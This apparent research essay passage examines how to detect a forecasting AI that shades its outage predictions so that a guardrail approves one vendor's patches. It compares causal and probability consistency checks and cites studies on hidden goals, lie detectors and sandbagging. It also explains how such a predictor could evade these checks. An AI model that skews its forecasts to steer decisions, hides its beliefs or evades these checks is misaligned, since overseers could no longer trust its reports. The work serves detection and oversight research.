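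A real predictor may not shade its answers this neatly, depending on how it computes them. One that uses an internal causal model may fall in the last row, where only a comparison with the records can reveal the shading. An examiner who doesn't know which kind of shading to expect should run all three checks. Each check uses the answer to the direct question, so running them together requires fewer answers than running them separately.

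### How often would an honest predictor fail?

The 2% false-alarm rate applies when an honest predictor's only errors are noise. But an honest predictor that is unsure of the graph or the mechanisms can have a causal residual even without noise. In the earlier example with two versions of an operating system, the honest residual was −0.05. With 24 answers, such a predictor would trigger the causal alarm about half the time. Asking more questions would cause more false alarms, since repetition reduces the noise but not the residual. The predictor's probabilities of an outage and no outage would still add up to 1.

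Probability checks also have a baseline level of inconsistency. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 language models 60 everyday scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked separately for the probabilities of success and failure. These should sum to 100%, but the average sum ranged from 92.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 116.6% for GLM-4.7-flash. The gap disappeared when the scenario stated the base rate.

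A gap of this size can hide the shading in the patch example. For GPT-5.4, the sum was 10 points too high on average. If an honest predictor with the same tendency gave a sum of 1.10 for the patch, understating the outage risk by 0.075 would lower the sum to 1.025 and make the predictor look more consistent.

The sum also doesn't show which outcome the predictor favours. Cho and Koshiyama call a sum above 100% optimistic, but it could come from overstating success, failure or both. They found that GPT-5.4-mini's average probabilities for success and failure were both above 50%. The causal residual is more informative here because a negative value means the direct forecast makes the patch look safer than the observational answers imply.

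The baseline depends heavily on the model and the prompt. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40% and 38%, but gave the combined range 82%.

Inconsistency was measured by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's answers. Per unit staked, this profit equals the smallest limit on changes to each answer that would still allow all the answers to be made consistent. It averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so on average the first model's answers had to change by up to about 0.2 percentage points each, and the second's by up to about 20.

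Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the inconsistency tenfold, and adding a news headline about the company increased it considerably. A guardrail's questions will probably contain a lot of background, so a baseline for inconsistency measured on short prompts without such details could be far too low.

An examiner also cannot safely use one model's baseline for another. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities that two systems gave to a label and its negation summed to 1. For Jev, the sum was off by an average of 0.142 when its answer was uncertain and 0.018 when it was confident. For Qwen3.8-27B, whose probabilities came from the first word of its answer, the sum was off by about 0.3 at every level of confidence. The two systems also tended to fail on different items.

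Inconsistency appears inside models as well as in their stated answers. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to estimate how strongly 12 models believed various statements, expressed as probabilities. The median adjustment needed to make these probabilities consistent ranged from 0.015 to 0.062 across subjects, though some of that could be error in the probes.

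Potash provides the best like-for-like comparison. In short artificial problems where the prompt supplied every number, the average violation of the law of total probability was at most 0.055 in log-odds for any model, and the average causal residual was at most 0.047. Causal checks therefore show no sign of a higher baseline on easy questions. On harder questions, where models had to interpret phrases such as "almost always correct", the average violation of total probability reached 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Potash included no causal questions of this harder kind.

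### What would point to a goal rather than an error?

A large disagreement is usually a sign of ordinary inaccuracy. In all seven of Potash's models, answers that disagreed strongly with the model's other answers were two to five times further from the truth than answers that agreed closely. An examiner can therefore learn little about whether the predictor has a goal from the size of a disagreement.

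A preference should leave a more specific pattern in the residuals. Suppose a predictor favours getting one vendor's patches installed. Its residuals should be negative for the probability of an outage with that vendor's patch and positive for the probability without it, since both errors make approval more likely. The residuals should disappear on matched questions that keep the same graph and numbers but use another vendor's patch.

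Looking for this pattern also increases sensitivity. If shading shifts each residual by 1.2 standard deviations, it shifts the average over ten patches by 1.2 × √10, or about 3.8, of the average's own standard deviations. Subtracting the average for ten matched patches adds noise and reduces this to about 2.7. The subtraction is still worthwhile because it removes any tendency that affects both vendors equally.

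Evidence is mixed on how often honest errors line up in this way. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate lasting inconsistency from the effect of wording. Most of the lasting inconsistency varied from item to item instead of leaning in one direction. For six of the seven models, the lean shared across items accounted for at most a sixth of the lasting inconsistency, measured in squared log-odds. A run of a dozen residuals with the same sign would therefore be unusual for these models.

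Cho and Koshiyama, by contrast, found a clear lean in every model, which seems to come partly from post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. They compared 11 models before and after this stage. The sum of the two probabilities fell in all five Qwen models and rose in all four Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. So a model's errors can share a sign even if nobody gave it a preference about the subject of the questions, such as exams or business plans. But the subject of the scenario explained only 3.7% of the variation, so subtracting the results on matched questions should remove most of a lean like this.

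The form of the check can also produce errors with the same sign. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested GPT-4 and three other models of that period on equations that combine several probabilities. The models' errors depended on how many probabilities were added and how many were subtracted. They explain this by supposing that models pull every answer towards a prior guess, as a person might after seeing only a few examples.

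For the patch, suppose the predictor moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.5, so its direct answer becomes 0.2975. The examiner might compare this with the sum of two other answers: the probability that a patched system is strained and fails, and the probability that it is calm and fails. These should be 0.20 and 0.075, but the predictor returns 0.23 and 0.1175, which add up to 0.3475. The direct answer is 0.05 lower, as if the predictor were understating the harm.

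The adjustment formula avoids this problem here because it averages the two outage rates. The pull has changed those rates to 0.185 and 0.41, and their average is 0.2975, the same as the direct answer. An examiner should therefore prefer checks that average several answers to checks that add them.

Biased training text is harder to rule out. A vendor's release notes describe what happens when engineers install its patch, while incident logs describe systems that already have it. If the notes understate outages, a predictor could learn to underestimate outage risk in its interventional answers while its observational answers stay accurate. Its residuals would be negative for this vendor and zero for others, the same pattern that a preference would produce. The Scientist AI design treats release notes as claims rather than facts, which should reduce this risk but can't remove it.

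Bengio and colleagues suggest that a statistical sign of intention is a system reliably producing an outcome that would almost never occur unless the system were aiming for it. Ten residuals that all favour approval show that the errors have a common source, since ten independent errors would all do so only once in 1,024 times. They don't establish intention, because that source could be the release notes.

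A better control keeps the vendor the same and changes whether anything depends on the answer. The examiner could ask about two similar patches from the vendor, one awaiting approval and one permanently withdrawn. Biased text should affect both forecasts, while a preference for getting patches installed gives the predictor a reason to skew only the forecast for the patch awaiting approval.

### Changing what the answers bring about

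*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of change to define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, the mouse starts going left once it learns this. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

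An examiner could apply this test to a predictor by describing two rules for how people will use its forecast. Under the first, the company installs the patch only if the forecast outage risk is low. Under the second, a team that studies failures installs it only if the forecast risk is high. Both times, the examiner asks how likely an outage is if someone installs the patch. The rule affects whether anyone installs the patch but not what happens afterwards, so an honest predictor should answer 0.275 under both.

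A predictor with the goal of getting the patch installed has a reason to answer 0.20 under the first rule and perhaps 0.35 under the second. The difference of 0.15 is 2.1 standard deviations, and calculating it requires only two answers and no causal graph. Biased release notes would lower both answers equally, so their effect would cancel out in the difference.

The causal residual shows whether a predictor's answers fit together, while Kenton and colleagues' test shows whether the answers depend on the effects they will have. A predictor can fail either one and pass the other. For example, a predictor that recomputes everything from a distorted mechanism has no residual, but its answers might still change with the rule.

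The opposite can happen if training has left the predictor with a fixed tendency to understate the risk of patches. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. These systems usually can't adapt once training ends, but training would have produced a different system if the world had been different.

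A predictor with a fixed habit would give 0.20 under both rules and pass the examiner's test, yet its forecast would be just as dangerous. A causal check could still detect the habit. To find out whether the habit exists because of its effects, researchers would have to examine the predictor's training, for example by retraining it where understating the risk no longer leads to approval.

A predictor can also pass because it lacks ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises Kenton and colleagues' approach, among others, for not separating how goal-directed a system is from how capable it is. A predictor that can't work out how each rule will use its forecast won't adapt, even if it has a preference.

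Even if the answers do change, the examiner still doesn't know what the predictor's goal is. It could be to get this patch approved, all patches approved or any proposal approved. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new situations.

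### What if training already penalises inconsistency?

The Scientist AI predictor's training is meant to penalise inconsistent probabilities, so failing a test of probabilistic consistency, which is close to what it was trained for, would be stronger evidence than usual. If an honest predictor's residuals rarely exceed 0.01 in size after this training, a residual of −0.075 stands out.

Passing would mean less if the predictor were trained with a penalty on the residual, because the penalty rewards agreement whether or not the answers are true. The predictor can remove the residual by correcting its forecast or by distorting its observational answers to match, and training favours correcting the forecast only where there are records to predict.

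A predictor may also learn to pass particular checks without becoming more consistent in general. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a program that generates questions related to a forecast and adjusts the forecast until the answers are consistent. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but not on other checks, and they became no more accurate. The program adjusted existing models' answers instead of retraining the models, so penalties during training might generalise better.

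An examiner can guard against this by keeping some checks out of training. For example, developers could train the predictor on the adjustment formula and leave the front-door formula for the test. This would catch a predictor that had learned to pass only the checks it was trained on, but not one that computes all its answers from a single distorted causal model.

### An experiment that could decide the question

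A direct comparison would need predictors that are known to have a preference and otherwise identical ones that don't. Researchers could start from one trained network and make three groups of copies, all trained on the same invented worlds:

- **Honest:** these predictors learn only to give accurate answers.
- **Preference:** these also receive a reward whenever a simulated guardrail approves a patch from one invented vendor.
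- **Biased text:** these receive no such reward, but some of their training text understates the risks of that vendor's patches.

The biased-text group is needed to show whether a test can distinguish a goal from a misleading source. Training could also penalize half of each group for inconsistency.

The program by Panayiotou and colleagues could supply the worlds, with known graphs and a chosen share of hidden variables. Its current questions are about the difference a treatment makes, so the researchers would have to add questions about the probability of an outage under each setting.

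The preference group must be free to find its own way of shading its answers. If the researchers lowered the direct answer by 0.075, they would be choosing a row of the detection table, and that choice would determine which kind of inconsistency appeared more sensitive.

They would also have to verify that the preference is real. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something. They found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said, and some may have learned only a reflex. They therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One believed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Similarly, a predictor with a real preference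 would forecast accurately when no decision depended on its forecasts, and would skew them for kinds of decision that were not in its training.

Cooney and colleagues then tested lie detectors on these models, using matched control questions about things the models had no reason to hide, such as the user's age. Three detectors used the model's internal activity or the probabilities of its words. On models that had merely been told to lie, their median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models it was between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. A fourth detector, which used the written reasoning, scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Testing consistency checks only on predictors that have been told to slant their answers would therefore be risky.

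The preference group should also not disclose its preference when asked. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with planted hidden behaviours, avoids models that readily disclose those behaviours, since such models are too easy to detect.

Each check would get the same number of answers, and the researchers would set its threshold on the honest group. *Telling FIBS* (2026) shows why the false-alarm rate has to be fixed. It tested three ways of detecting lies in eight models with hidden goals. For the typical model, the methods rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer at least 91% of the time, but they caught only about 40% of the lies when false alarms were limited to 2%. One method used only the model's own report and did almost as well as the two that read internal activity. The experiment should therefore include direct questioning as a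 simple alternative to consistency checks.

Setting a threshold with a low false-alarm rate requires many honest predictors. With 100 of them, the threshold for a 2% rate depends on the two that look most suspicious, so the researchers would need closer to 1,000 or would have to accept a higher rate.

None of these studies compares causal checks with probability checks. The closest evidence on which distortions would go undetected comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which tests for deliberate underperformance by comparing a model's pattern of answers with those of 171 genuine models. With a 10% false-alarm rate and a plain prompt, the test caught 10 of 11 cases where the model underperformed only on selected questions, but 2 of 11 where it underperformed on all of them. Causal checks may likewise catch predictors that distort selected answers but miss those that distort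 all their answers consistently.

The experiment would support the causal test if it caught clearly more of the preference group than the probability checks did, without flagging the biased-text group as often. If most of the preference group distorted only the direct answer, the probability checks would be enough, and they take less effort. If the predictors trained with a consistency penalty kept their preference and passed every check, examiners would need records or tests like Kenton and colleagues' to catch them.
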